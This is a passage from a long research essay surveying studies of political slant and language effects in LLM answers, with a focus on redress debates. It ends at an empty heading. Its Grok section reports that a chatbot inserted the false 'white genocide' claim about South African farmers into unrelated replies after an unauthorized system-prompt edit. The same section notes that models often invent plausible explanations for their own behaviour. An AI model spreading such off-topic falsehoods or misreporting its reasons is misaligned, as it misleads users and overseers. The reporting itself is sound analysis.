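To measure perceived slant, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked 10,007 Americans to compare pairs of answers from 24 models made by eight companies, which produced 180,126 judgements, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw this slant in all eight companies' models, and Democrats saw it in seven companies' models. Harrison reports that the perceived slant of OpenAI's models was four times that of Google's, and that xAI's models had the second-highest perceived slant.

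Readers were reacting to answers such as one in which a model from the Chinese company Alibaba wrote that the death penalty should end because human life is always valuable, without mentioning victims' families or deterrence. Similarly, an answer about reparations could contain only true sentences and still look slanted if it described the harm slavery did to the descendants of enslaved people but left out the objection that today's taxpayers are innocent.

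Those results are from May 2025. Hall's later account, *AI's Political Architecture*, covers the major models released by late summer that year. Americans rated Grok the most left-wing of them.

In June 2026 the Washington Post put the same researchers' questions to six models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model had to answer in no more than 30 words (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*), and a reporter marked whether the answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one. Gemini gave both sides in 93%, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but a larger number of its answers were entirely left-leaning. Even Arya,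 which the social network Gab says it built on conservative principles, gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones.

The companies disputed the test. Google and OpenAI said they could not reproduce the one-sided answers. Anthropic said that the test did not reflect how most people use Claude, which generally has more room for context. Both sides of the sample question do fit into exactly 30 words:

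> Supporters say families who lost land unjustly should get it back, while opponents say innocent buyers should be paid. They disagree about who should bear the loss from the original wrong.

This leaves out the law and the people who would return the land and pay the owner. The word limit therefore doesn't excuse leaving out one side entirely, but it forces a model to drop something. A model that covers both sides in 300 words may cover only one side in 30 words, so the 80% figure probably overstates how one-sided ChatGPT's ordinary answers are.

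The Post's scoring can also miss a lean. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a model that always mentions both sides but picks the left-wing policy whenever someone makes it choose. The Post would have scored that model as balanced.

*IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to everyday use by asking ten older models for essays, blog posts and other texts on 212 issues. It compared the texts with American voters' opinions on 20 issues, and the texts were closer to Democrats' views on 17. The voters were volunteers on a website, so they may not represent either party well.

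The researchers also asked the models for texts arguing a particular side. GPT-4o-mini consistently complied with requests to argue in favour on 167 issues and against on 197. Helping one side more than the other is separate from stating an opinion, but the two are related. Across the ten models, the more often a model praised something by default, the less often it wrote a purely negative text about it on request.

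A model's general lean is weak evidence of its position on redress. For example, GPT-4o-mini's texts about racism and racial discrimination were overwhelmingly negative. Both supporters and opponents of affirmative action would approve, since many opponents call affirmative action itself racial discrimination.

### Sweden and Denmark

Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, adapted this method for Sweden's September 2026 election. They combined 107 policy proposals with 77 writing tasks, all in Swedish, and collected about 146,000 usable texts from six models. None of the proposals concerns redress, although Sweden has a long-running dispute over the land rights of the Sámi, an Indigenous people of northern Europe.

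Another model scored each text from +2, if it only supported the proposal, to −2, if it only opposed it. On whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, Grok wrote 74 texts that could be scored: 11 at +2, one at +1, 25 at 0, 17 at −1 and 20 at −2. Its average was

(22 + 1 − 17 − 40) / 74 ≈ −0.46

The other five models averaged +0.83. Grok was also more favourable than the others to deporting dual citizens and to life sentences for teenagers. The researchers have not finished checking the scoring model against human readers.

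OpenAI's model wrote mostly balanced texts on 77 of the 107 proposals. Grok did so on only nine, and on 50 most of its texts gave only arguments in favour. No model argued mainly against any proposal. The wording of the requests probably explains much of this. One of the "neutral" requests was for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which calls for only one side. Similarly, an obedient model would support returning land taken under racial laws if asked to write about why it should be returned, and oppose it if asked to write about why the current owners should keep it.

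All six models came out closest to the Social Democrats, Sweden's main centre-left party, with Grok almost equally close to the centre-right Moderates, but none of the differences between parties was statistically reliable. The method also favours parties with mild positions. Bruinsma and colleagues scored each party at ±1 (mild) or ±2 (strong) on every proposal, never at 0. A perfectly balanced model would score 0 throughout, so its distance would be 1 from a party with only mild views and 2 from a party with only strong ones. The actual distances ranged from 1.45 to 1.92. A model that mostly writes balanced texts could therefore come out closest to a party with mild positions without sharing its politics.

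The Swedish figures also show that a model with balanced defaults can still help one side more than the other. OpenAI's model argued for a proposal 83% of the time when asked to, and against one 98% of the time. This gap was slightly wider than any other model's. Grok, whose defaults were much less balanced, had the narrowest gap, at 93% and 97%. If the same pattern held for redress, someone campaigning against a new quota would get a usable text from OpenAI's model somewhat more often than someone campaigning for it.

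Each request in this study began a new conversation. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Bruinsma says the team next wants to learn what happens when a chatbot has a user's history. Geng and colleagues' results suggest that this history could matter a great deal.

The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* reports that researchers in Denmark tested models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and other chatbots in February and March 2026. They had the models answer questionnaires that Danish voters use to compare candidates. Every model's answers placed it at the centre or to the left, near parties such as the Social Democrats. The researchers then created fictional voters from real candidates' answers and asked chatbots which party each should vote for. The chatbots recommended three parties far too often: the left-wing Red–Green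 Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the free-market Liberal Alliance. For some chatbots, the first choice was never the Conservatives, the liberal party Venstre or the Denmark Democrats, all of which are on the right.

The two Danish results do not match well. If the models had recommended parties close to their own answers, they would not have favoured the Liberal Alliance. The recommendations may depend less on political distance than on how much the models' training text, which was mostly English, covered each party.

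### Why the tests disagree

The Post's test made OpenAI's model look the most partisan, while the Swedish study made it look the most balanced. The two teams used different versions of the model and different languages, and the Swedish team allowed much longer answers. Even small changes in method can matter. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) reports that the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz, exaggerates the bias of some models. Rewording the prompts changed the results significantly, and restricting how a model could answer made its output unpredictable.

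The strongest evidence that the type of question matters comes from Switzerland. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) first gave 66 models a questionnaire from Smartvote, a website that matches Swiss voters with candidates. The models agreed most with left-wing parties and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party, much as earlier studies would predict. Barmettler then asked nine leading models to vote Yes or No on 48 national referendums held between 2021 and 2026. Gemini refused nearly all the questions in the main version of the test, which left eight models.

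The eight models agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the Centre, a moderate party, on the questionnaire, but they agreed with the Centre 22 points more on the referendums. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict which side it took on the referendums.

Two models rejected most proposals, whether progressive or conservative. Grok voted No on 45 of the 48 and Mistral's model on 40. Grok rejected 91% of the proposals where Yes was the progressive vote and 94% of those where Yes was the conservative vote. For Mistral's model, the figures were 78% and 88%. Testing only the progressive proposals would have made both models look right-wing.

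Barmettler thinks the most useful explanation is that models endorse progressive principles but are less likely to support specific bills that have costs. That is plausible, but the two tests also differed in other ways. The main referendum test gave models only a short official summary, while the questionnaire included arguments on both sides, allowed four answers instead of two, and covered different policies.

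The models may also have memorised the results. OpenAI's model matched the public's vote on 47 of the 48 referendums. Centre parties are usually on the winning side in Swiss referendums, so a model that repeated the results would look centrist. Barmettler disagrees, arguing that memory could not explain the move towards the centre because knowing who won does not determine which party a model agrees with. Models did about as well on votes held after their release, which counts against memory, but for two of the models there were only eight such votes each.

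If the Swiss pattern extended to redress, a model might agree that families should get back land taken under racial laws but reject a bill to return it. Two past California ballots would allow a fairly direct test. In 1996 voters there passed Proposition 209, which banned racial preferences in public universities, jobs and contracts. In 2020 they rejected Proposition 16, which would have lifted the ban. A consistent supporter of affirmative action would vote No on the first and Yes on the second, and a consistent opponent would do the reverse. A model that voted No on both would be favoring whatever law was in force. Researchers would have to disguise the proposals, since models' training data includes the results of both votes.

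### Whether supporting redress is left-wing

American audits generally treat support for affirmative action or reparations as a left-wing position. That label fits current American politics but describes even recent American history poorly. Richard Nixon's administration required contractors on federal building projects to set goals for hiring minority workers, and Ronald Reagan signed the law that compensated interned Japanese Americans.

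The label "left-wing" fits support for redress less well in some other countries. In New Zealand, governments led by the centre-right National Party negotiated the Waikato-Tainui and Ngāi Tahu settlements. In South Africa, the Democratic Alliance says it supports land restitution but opposes expropriation without compensation. A model that supported returning land and compensating the owner would agree with a party that few South Africans consider left-wing.

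India shows how an American scoring key could score an answer backwards. In 2019 the government of the Bharatiya Janata Party, a right-wing Hindu nationalist party, proposed the quota for economically weaker sections, and the lower house approved it by 323 votes to 3. The Dravida Munnetra Kazhagam, which grew out of a movement against upper-caste dominance, was one of the parties that opposed the quota, objecting that it excluded the lower castes. An American key that counted support for any quota as left-wing would put the Hindu nationalists on the left and the Dravida Munnetra Kazhagam on the right.

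Some of the American finding may still carry over to other countries. People everywhere use largely the same models, and Barmettler found that American and Chinese ones gave similar answers to the Swiss questionnaire. Röttger and colleagues suggest that models may support same-sex marriage because developers trained them to encourage fairness and kindness, rather than because Democrats support it. Such training could make a model sympathetic to dispossessed families in any country, but also to a blameless buyer, so it does not predict who the model would say should pay.

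The European studies are a reason for caution because models that sided with Democrats in the United States ended up near the middle in Sweden. Bruinsma and colleagues attribute this partly to Sweden's politics being further left overall than America's. The same could happen with redress. An answer saying that the state should buy land and return it to families who lost it under racial laws would sound left-wing to many Americans. In South Africa, the government has been doing this since 1995, and the Economic Freedom Fighters would attack the answer from the left for supporting any payment to the owners.

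## Do answers change with the language and the country named?

South Africans can ask a model about land restitution in English, Afrikaans or isiZulu. If the answer changes with the language, the model is localizing its answers without being told to. That might help users if the differences followed the local debate about land, but the model may simply be repeating what people have most often written in each language. Researchers have looked for such differences mainly in answers about wars, borders and inventions, so most of the evidence bears on redress only indirectly.

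### National versions of the past

Claims for redress begin with an account of what happened and who was to blame, and countries often disagree about both. In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) tested which country's account models choose. They collected 109 events from conflicts involving the United States, Britain, China and the Soviet Union, mostly between the 18th and early 21st centuries, and wrote a neutral description and two national viewpoints for each. A model had to choose one viewpoint, call both equally correct, or call both wrong or misleading. In an item on the Greek Civil War, the American viewpoint is that US aid helped defend Greek democracy, and the Soviet one is that Western powers interfered with a popular movement for self-determination.

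On events involving the United States and China, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini chose the American viewpoint 81% of the time and the Chinese one 19%. GigaChat-Max, a Russian model, also preferred the American viewpoint, by 71% to 14%. Asking for an unbiased answer changed little. When told "You are a Chinese patriot", all four models chose the Chinese viewpoint at least 93% of the time. That instruction assigns a role, so the result does not show how the models would answer a user who merely mentions living in China.

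Salnikov and colleagues repeated the test in Russian, French and Chinese and report only marginal differences. Their tables show some larger differences, but in no consistent direction. Of 14 events involving the United States and China, GPT-4o-mini favoured the American viewpoint on 11 in English and 8 in Chinese. Qwen2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, favoured it on 4 in English and 7 in Chinese.

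Language mattered more in an earlier study of borders. *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (2023), by Bryan Li, Samar Haider and Chris Callison-Burch, introduced BorderLines, a set of questions about some 250 disputed territories in the languages of the countries that claim them. One question, asked in Chinese, Tagalog and Vietnamese, is whether the Spratly Islands belong to China, the Philippines or Vietnam. According to a project summary from the University of Pennsylvania, the data cover 48 languages, and all the popular models tested answered inconsistently. Larger models tended to do worse.

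The results may differ because Salnikov and colleagues gave the model both accounts to compare, while BorderLines named the claimants but left the model to recall the history. The sample question, about returning land even if present owners are not paid, also supplies no history.

Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same question, different history*, found further evidence that what models recall depends on the language of the question. In June 2026 they asked eleven models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, about 21 disputed inventions and discoveries in twelve languages, and analysed about 75,900 answers. When asked in Russian who invented the radio, the models mentioned Alexander Popov, whom Russia honours with an annual Radio Day, in 85% of answers, compared with 48% in the other eleven languages. Asking in Chinese raised mentions of Bi Sheng, an early printer, from 79% to 98%,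 and asking in Portuguese raised mentions of the Brazilian aviator Alberto Santos-Dumont from 66% to 81%. The Wright brothers and Isaac Newton appeared in nearly every answer in every language.

Across all the claimants, asking in the language of a claimant's country multiplied the models' odds of mentioning that claimant by 1.8. This raises a 50% chance of a mention to about 64%.

Only 4.6% of answers left out the dispute altogether and gave a single name as settled fact. The share was 11.2% when the question was open and 3.1% when it named two candidates. If answers about land follow the same pattern, a user who already knows which community lost a valley will probably read about that community, while a user who asks only about the valley's history may not.

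### Taking sides in two languages

A model can mention Popov without endorsing his claim. Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, tested whether language also changes the side a model takes. They chose 60 political issues from American and Chinese news and asked four models to write letters, reports and stories about them in English and Chinese. One prompt asks for a letter to the user's boss about China's control over Tibet. Each model received 36,000 prompts, which combined the 60 issues with 100 writing tasks, three framings and two languages. Another model then classified the texts by stance. The table gives the results for the 30 issues about China. The remaining texts on those issues were neutral or refusals.

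| Model | Favourable, in English | Favourable, in Chinese | Critical, in English | Critical, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 11% | 31% | 33% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 | 12% | 22% | 40% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16% | 38% | 34% | 15% |
| Qwen3 | 13% | 39% | 27% | 11% |

All four models wrote more favourably about these issues in Chinese. Across all 60 issues, switching languages changed the mix of stances slightly more than switching from an American model to a Chinese one. Tibet, a dispute over who should govern a people's land, was among the five China-related issues on which DeepSeek's stance changed most with language.

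Style may explain some of this, since Chinese prompts also produced more wholly favourable texts on issues about the United States. GPT-4o-mini's share of such texts rose from 10% to 19%. But style can't explain all of it, because DeepSeek and Qwen also became more critical on those issues when they wrote in Chinese.

Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, put 24 sensitive questions to nine models. They also tested whether translating a question into the languages of the countries involved changed the models' stances. One question was which side is justified in the dispute between Greece and Türkiye over islands in the Aegean Sea. In English, all nine models backed Greece. GPT-4o-mini also backed Greece in Greek, but in Turkish it backed Türkiye. On the seven questions that involved countries with different languages,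 stances reversed between the two languages in 36.7% of cases.

Translation changed slightly more stances than any other method. Among the seven models that could answer the translated questions (two could not), translation changed 30 stances and an opposing argument changed 27. The comparison is uneven because Alali and colleagues translated only 18 of the 24 questions, which understates the effect of language, and counted a change in either language for disputes with two, which overstates it.

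No method changed any model's view that Palestinians are oppressed, or that four Arab states were wrong to blockade Qatar. The question closest to redress was whether Palestinians are entitled to their land. All nine models said yes at first, and eight changed their stance under one of the methods. But the reversed question was whether Israelis are entitled to their land, and it is consistent to answer yes to both, so some of the recorded changes may not be real changes in stance.

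In these disputes, each language is spoken mostly by one side. Helwe, Balalau and Ceolin (2025), in *Navigating the Political Compass*, tested more generally whether language and nationality affect models' answers. They gave 15 models the Political Compass Test, whose 62 statements include "Sex outside marriage is usually immoral". The test scores respondents on an economic and a social scale, each running from −10 to 10. They translated it into the 33 official languages of the world's 50 most populous countries. In a separate run, they kept the questions in English and assigned the models a nationality with a phrase such as "As a French citizen".

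A model's positions lay on average 3.15 points from their centre when the language varied, and 1.24 points when only the nationality varied. Some of the extra spread across languages may be noise, since no model could complete the test in more than 28 of the 33 languages. In Thai, every model answered "strongly disagree" to every statement, which Helwe and colleagues suspect could be due to a bad translation. They did not compare any of the positions with public opinion in the 50 countries.

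### Studies that find little change

Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They used 239 statements, in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian, from websites that match European voters with parties. They tested 15 models with varied wording and kept the six whose answers were reasonably steady. Those six showed no significant overall difference between English and the other languages. The clearest exception was environmental protection, which their answers favored more in German, Spanish and Italian than in English. Excluding the erratic models may have removed much of what other researchers count as an effect of language.

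The effect may also depend on the question. In *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026) took questions, such as whether work is a duty towards society, from the European Values Study, a long-running opinion survey that human translators had already put into eight languages. They asked each question in 5,760 versions, varying the language, the order of the answers, the symbols beside them and the last character of the prompt. Only seven of more than thirty models were steady enough to study further. These seven gave the same answer in every language on some questions, but their answers to others varied with the language.

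Two of the items concern preference in employment, which is fairly close to affirmative action. Llama 3.1 70B, the most consistent model, almost always gave the same answer on favouring men over women for jobs. Its answers on favouring a country's own nationals varied far more, though the published figure combines the effect of language with that of other changes to the prompt. A model's consistency across languages may therefore depend on the kind of preference, and nobody has tested this for caste or race.

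### How wording can pass for a language effect

A translated question differs from the original in more than its language. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, separated some of these differences by giving five models several versions of the Political Compass in English, Spanish and French. With the official versions, the old model GPT-3.5 had an economic score of −5.651 in English and −3.526 in Spanish. Higher scores are further right, so the apparent effect of Spanish was

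−3.526 − (−5.651) = +2.125

A new machine translation into Spanish gave a similar result, +2.656. The researchers then reworded the statements in each language by translating them into German and back, which was meant to preserve their meaning. With the reworded statements, the difference between Spanish and English was almost zero (−0.031). Four of the five models now looked clearly more left-wing in Spanish than in English, compared with only one before.

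Rewording also changed the results within English, where the economic scores of four models rose by between 0.9 and 2.5 points. The largest rise exceeded the supposed effect of Spanish on GPT-3.5. A researcher comparing one English text with one Spanish text could not have known whether a difference came from the language or the wording. Some differences survived rewording, such as GPT-3.5's large shift to the right in French, which was 4.781 points before rewording and 2.594 after. Levy Yeyati and colleagues conclude that language affects the scores, but that the size of a particular shift, and sometimes its direction, depends on the wording and the test.

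Translation errors can also make a model's answers differ between languages. Alali and colleagues asked in English which side is justified in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Their published Ukrainian version keeps that question, but the Russian one has roughly "which side came forward in the conflict". If a model answered the Russian and Ukrainian versions differently, the mistranslation might be the reason.

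A question about land could easily go wrong in this way. The sample question speaks of owners who "are not paid". An Afrikaans translator might naturally write *sonder vergoeding*, "without compensation", which is also part of a political slogan, *onteiening sonder vergoeding*. If the answer in Afrikaans were more hostile, the slogan could be the reason. To find out, a researcher would also have to ask in English about "expropriation without compensation" and in Afrikaans about owners who receive no money.

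### Whether the changes follow local opinion

Answers can differ between languages without getting closer to local opinion. In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) compared a model's civic and moral judgements with two large international surveys. The judgements varied with language but did not reproduce the moral differences between countries. The few differences that Weeber and colleagues found did not match opinion polls either.

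*Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) reports a survey of professionals on whether models' medical answers should be consistent across languages or adapt to them. The researchers gave models the same survey in English, German or Spanish and told them to answer as, for example, a medical professional in Germany. The human experts' views varied by country, but the models' answers changed with the language of the survey and hardly changed with the country named. In the medical role, models chose consistency 84% of the time in English and 69% in German, although German was the language most associated with support for consistency among the human experts.

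These differences probably come from the training text. Alali and colleagues suggest that a Turkish prompt makes a model draw more on Turkish documents, which more often support Türkiye's position. This is plausible but hard to confirm, because outsiders seldom know what text a model was trained on. Guey and colleagues did a rough check using the length of each inventor's Wikipedia article in each language, but length explained very little of the advantage that inventors had in their own country's language. They still suspect that the advantage comes from the wider body of news, schoolbooks and forum posts, which they could not measure.

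Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, offer some indirect support. They measured how well models predict texts from different political parties in 37 languages. Models generally predicted social-democratic texts more easily than nationalist ones, and the pattern was almost the same before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. This suggests that models acquire such differences early, from the documents they first learn to predict.

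Later training can still shift a model's opinions in several languages at once. Weeber and colleagues trained two models on English party manifestos to make them more left-wing or more right-wing, and the models' answers shifted almost equally in all five languages tested. A developer who trains a model in English to discuss affirmative action in American terms may also change its answers in Hindi, without looking at any Indian material.

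### English, and languages with little written text

In South Africa, India and New Zealand, many people on both sides of a redress dispute would ask about it in English. Researchers have often avoided this situation. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024), a study of how well models represent national values, used languages largely confined to one country, because training text in a language shared by many countries may reflect very different values. English is an extreme case of such a language. A question in English about "reservation" or "land claims" does not indicate which country's debate is meant, and American text is plentiful. If a language effect exists, it would probably lead models to draw on the same material for users in all three countries.

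Other languages are better evidence of the user's country, but a model can still misjudge who the user is. A question in Afrikaans almost certainly comes from southern Africa. More Coloured than white South Africans speak Afrikaans at home ("Coloured" is the South African term for a group of largely mixed descent), and many of them come from families that the government removed from their homes under the Group Areas Act. A model might still associate the language with white farmers. A question in Marathi might come from a Dalit student or from a member of a landowning caste that wants a quota of its own.

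*Bias Beyond Borders* (2026), a follow-up to the 50-country test, included Afrikaans, but its prompt also gave the model the role of an Afrikaans-speaking assistant. Any change in the answers could therefore come from the role, the language or both.

When the parties to a dispute speak different languages, answers that vary by language could divide them further. A farmer who asks in Afrikaans and a labour tenant who asks in isiZulu might get different histories of the same farm. Levy Yeyati and colleagues point out that people cannot object to a difference they never see, and most users read answers only in their own language.

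Communities with little text online are worse off. Guey and colleagues note that a model can give a people's own account in their language only if it has learned from enough text in that language. About 4% of New Zealanders can hold a conversation in Māori, so most Māori would ask about Treaty settlements in English. The ǂKhomani San, who won a land claim in the Kalahari in 1999, mostly speak Afrikaans or Nama, and by that year only a few elderly people still spoke their ancestral language, Nǀuu. Much of the evidence for their claim was spoken testimony, so a model asked about that land in Afrikaans would rely mainly on what other people had written.

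The research has the same gap, since the published averages omit the languages in which models are least reliable. Nine of the twelve languages that Guey and colleagues used are European, and Helwe and colleagues tested a model in a language only if the model could translate an English text into that language and back.

### A test on redress

A more informative experiment would ask about redress itself and vary the language, the stated country and the legal status of the measure independently. Researchers could write ten questions on land restitution, affirmative action and reparations, and have people who know each country's politics translate them into English, Afrikaans, isiZulu, Hindi, Marathi and Māori. Each question would name South Africa, India, New Zealand or no country. It would describe the measure as existing law, as a proposal, or without mentioning its status. With four wordings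 in each language and five repetitions, the number of prompts for each model would be

10 × 6 × 4 × 3 × 4 × 5 = 14,400

That is less than half the number Lim and Röttger used.

A model may know the real law and contradict the legal status given in the prompt. A small invented measure avoids this, such as a scholarship that one city reserves for the grandchildren of people whom the state removed from their homes. Half the prompts should request an answer in English, whatever the language of the question. Guey and colleagues recommend holding the answer's language fixed because the models they tested nearly always replied in the language of the question, so they could not separate the effect of the question's language from that of the answer's.

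Unusual combinations of language and country would be the most useful. Suppose a model's answers favor returning land more when the question is in isiZulu, even when the land is in New Zealand. The answers can't reflect opinion in New Zealand, where hardly anyone speaks isiZulu, so the language itself must be affecting them. If answers about South Africa are alike in all six languages but differ from answers about New Zealand, the country is affecting them. If four English wordings produce as much variation as six languages, the researchers should make no claim about language. If answers support the scholarship when it exists but oppose it when it is only proposed, they show status quo bias.

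To score the answers against local opinion, the researchers would put the same questions to representative samples in each country, with extra interviews among Māori, Dalits, land claimants and present owners. One simple measure compares two differences. Let *h* be the share of people in a country who support a measure, and *m* the share of the model's answers that support it when the question names that country. For South Africa (SA) and New Zealand (NZ),

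*T* = (*m*<sub>SA</sub> − *m*<sub>NZ</sub>) / (*h*<sub>SA</sub> − *h*<sub>NZ</sub>)

Suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of South Africans and 20% of New Zealanders support a measure, while the model supports it in 45% of its answers about South Africa and 35% of those about New Zealand. Then *T* = 10/40 = 0.25, which means the difference between the model's answers for the two countries is a quarter of the difference in public support. A value near 0 would mean that the model's answers barely change with local opinion, and a negative value would mean that they change in the opposite direction.

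The survey results also need caution because they depend on how the model is tested. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovicky (2026) found that a model can look more or less like the public depending on whether it reasons before answering and how the researcher selects its output. Models' answers to different questions were also more strongly correlated than people's are. A model could match average Indian support for two quotas and still fail to reflect the many Indians who favour one and reject the other, so researchers should compare combinations of answers as well as averages.

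A high *T* would not make a model fair, since it would mean telling people in each country what most of them already think. The researchers should therefore also record whether each answer states the law correctly and how many of the main local views it includes. The law and views an answer presents should change with the country, but not when a user switches from English to isiZulu.

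## Who sets a model's framing, and how framing affects readers

Differences between a model's answers in different languages probably come mostly from training text that nobody wrote with chatbots in mind. People also deliberately shape a model's framing, meaning which facts an answer includes, where it starts the story, which words it uses and what it emphasises. Companies that build models have the most control, but governments, operators and users have some too. In May 2025, a change to one company's instructions for its chatbot led it to make a false claim about South African farmers to people who had asked about baseball.

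### Grok on 14 May 2025

Users of the social network X can tag Grok, xAI's chatbot, and get a public reply. For several hours on 14 May 2025, many of the replies brought up "white genocide", the claim that white South Africans, especially farmers, are targets of a campaign of extermination. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes a request for a baseball player's statistics, which Grok answered before moving on to attacks on white farmers. *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’* (Nolan and Smith, 2025) reports that when a user asked how many times HBO had changed its name, Grok gave the number and then added a paragraph about genocide.

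That paragraph mentioned the claim that a genocide was happening, noted that courts and experts attribute the attacks to general crime, and expressed scepticism of "both narratives". It didn't assert that the claim was true, but a reader who had never heard of it would have thought it was an open question.

xAI explained itself late the next day. Its statement, quoted in Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, blamed "an unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, which had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI did not name the person responsible. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and hire a team to monitor answers around the clock. In February, another edit had briefly stopped Grok from naming Donald Trump or Elon Musk,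 xAI's founder, as prominent spreaders of misinformation. xAI blamed an employee for that edit and reversed it.

The promised checks guard against a rogue employee but not a decision by the company. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic material after xAI had told it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. xAI had started publishing its prompts, which let reporters find that instruction but did not prevent the posts.

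When Nolan and Smith asked Grok about the May incident, it replied that its creators had instructed it to accept white genocide as real. This is weak evidence, because models often invent plausible reasons for their behaviour and Grok may have picked up the theory from people discussing it on X. The problem also seemed to be over by the time the reporters asked, so the instruction may no longer have been in the prompt. The explanation also fits poorly with the replies that declared scepticism. xAI's statement confirms that somebody told Grok how to respond on a political topic, but not what the instruction was.

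South African records do not support the genocide claim. Nolan and Smith report police data suggesting that farm attacks affect all racial groups and that theft is usually the motive. Police counted six murders on farms in the first three months of 2025, out of 5,727 nationwide, and five of the six victims were Black. Farmers' groups say the police undercount, but their own totals are usually in the dozens each year. In February 2025 the Western Cape High Court blocked a bequest to a white supremacist group and called the idea of a white genocide "clearly imagined". Courts have been less consistent about the anti-apartheid song "Kill the Boer", which Grok also kept mentioning. A judge ruled in 2011 that it was hate speech, but a later court disagreed. In March 2025 the Constitutional Court refused to hear an appeal. A model can acknowledge that violence on farms is real and frightening without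 treating it as genocide.

The incident came during an international dispute over land. President Cyril Ramaphosa had signed the Expropriation Act in January 2025. In February Trump cited the Act, which was not in force, when he cut aid to South Africa and offered refuge to Afrikaners. The first group of Afrikaners arrived in the United States two days before Grok's replies. The sample question, about returning land even if its present owners are not paid, concerns who bears the cost of a past wrong. A reply about genocide would change the subject to whether the owners will survive, and would make the claimants look like a threat.

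### What the US government asks of models

Two months later Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), the order on ideological neutrality in the models that federal agencies buy. It requires models to be truthful, to put historical accuracy first, and not to manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Its description of DEI covers distorting facts about race and discriminating by race, but also "incorporation of concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism.

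These requirements can conflict when the subject is redress. Suppose an official asks why white South Africans own most privately held farmland. An accurate answer has to mention the laws that kept Africans from buying it, which many people would call systemic racism. The order doesn't forbid this explanation, since it is aimed at manipulated answers, not at any mention of a concept. But a cautious company might drop the term, or the whole explanation, to avoid losing a contract.

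The order still allows developers to build in a political judgement if the user asks for it or can readily see it. Companies can meet the requirement to be open about such judgements by disclosing system prompts, specifications or test results. The order also advises the government to hesitate to regulate models in the private market.

In December 2025, the White House budget office (OMB) issued a memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, explaining how agencies should apply the order. New contracts must require compliance, but agencies need to change existing ones only "to the extent practicable", or before extending them. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the memo lapses in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. Every seller must supply a usage policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for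 users and a way to report biased answers. An agency may also ask for system prompts, the results of bias tests, and details of any changes made to comply with another government's regulations. The memo restates the neutrality rule without the words "such as DEI", which remain in the order.

The government has not yet applied the rule to Grok, the best-known case. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, writes that her organisation and others complained to OMB that Grok violated the order, citing "white genocide" among their examples. In March 2026 agencies were still using Grok widely, including on a Defense Department platform with more than 3 million users. Hickok is a party to the complaint, but her criticism is easy to check against the text of the memo, which lets companies supply their own test results and does not require an independent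 evaluation.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, has proposed going beyond government purchases. Under its draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), published in July, a company could be deceiving consumers if it secretly steered its model towards an ideological goal. *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, quotes the draft's example of a company that distorts factual answers to correct "what the developer believes are ‘historical injustices’ in the facts". Ordinary errors would not count as deception, and a company could protect itself by disclosing its aims, but a line buried in its terms of service would not be enough.

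Changing the facts of a dispossession to suit one side would be wrong under every view of fairness in this debate. Choices about emphasis are harder to judge. If a developer trained a model to mention the Natives Land Act whenever someone asked who owns South Africa's farmland, a claimants' group would call that necessary context, while an official might call it an undisclosed agenda. The law firm Arnold & Porter expects companies to object that the draft does not clearly define "accuracy" or "objectivity".

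Organisations that rarely agree have opposed the FTC's proposal. The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, warns of a "Federal Truth Commission" in *WLF Urges FTC to Withdraw Unconstitutional “Ideological Bias” Proposal* (2026). Noble and Tsukayama (2026), writing for the digital rights group EFF in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, say the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth.

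### Limits on speech that cross borders

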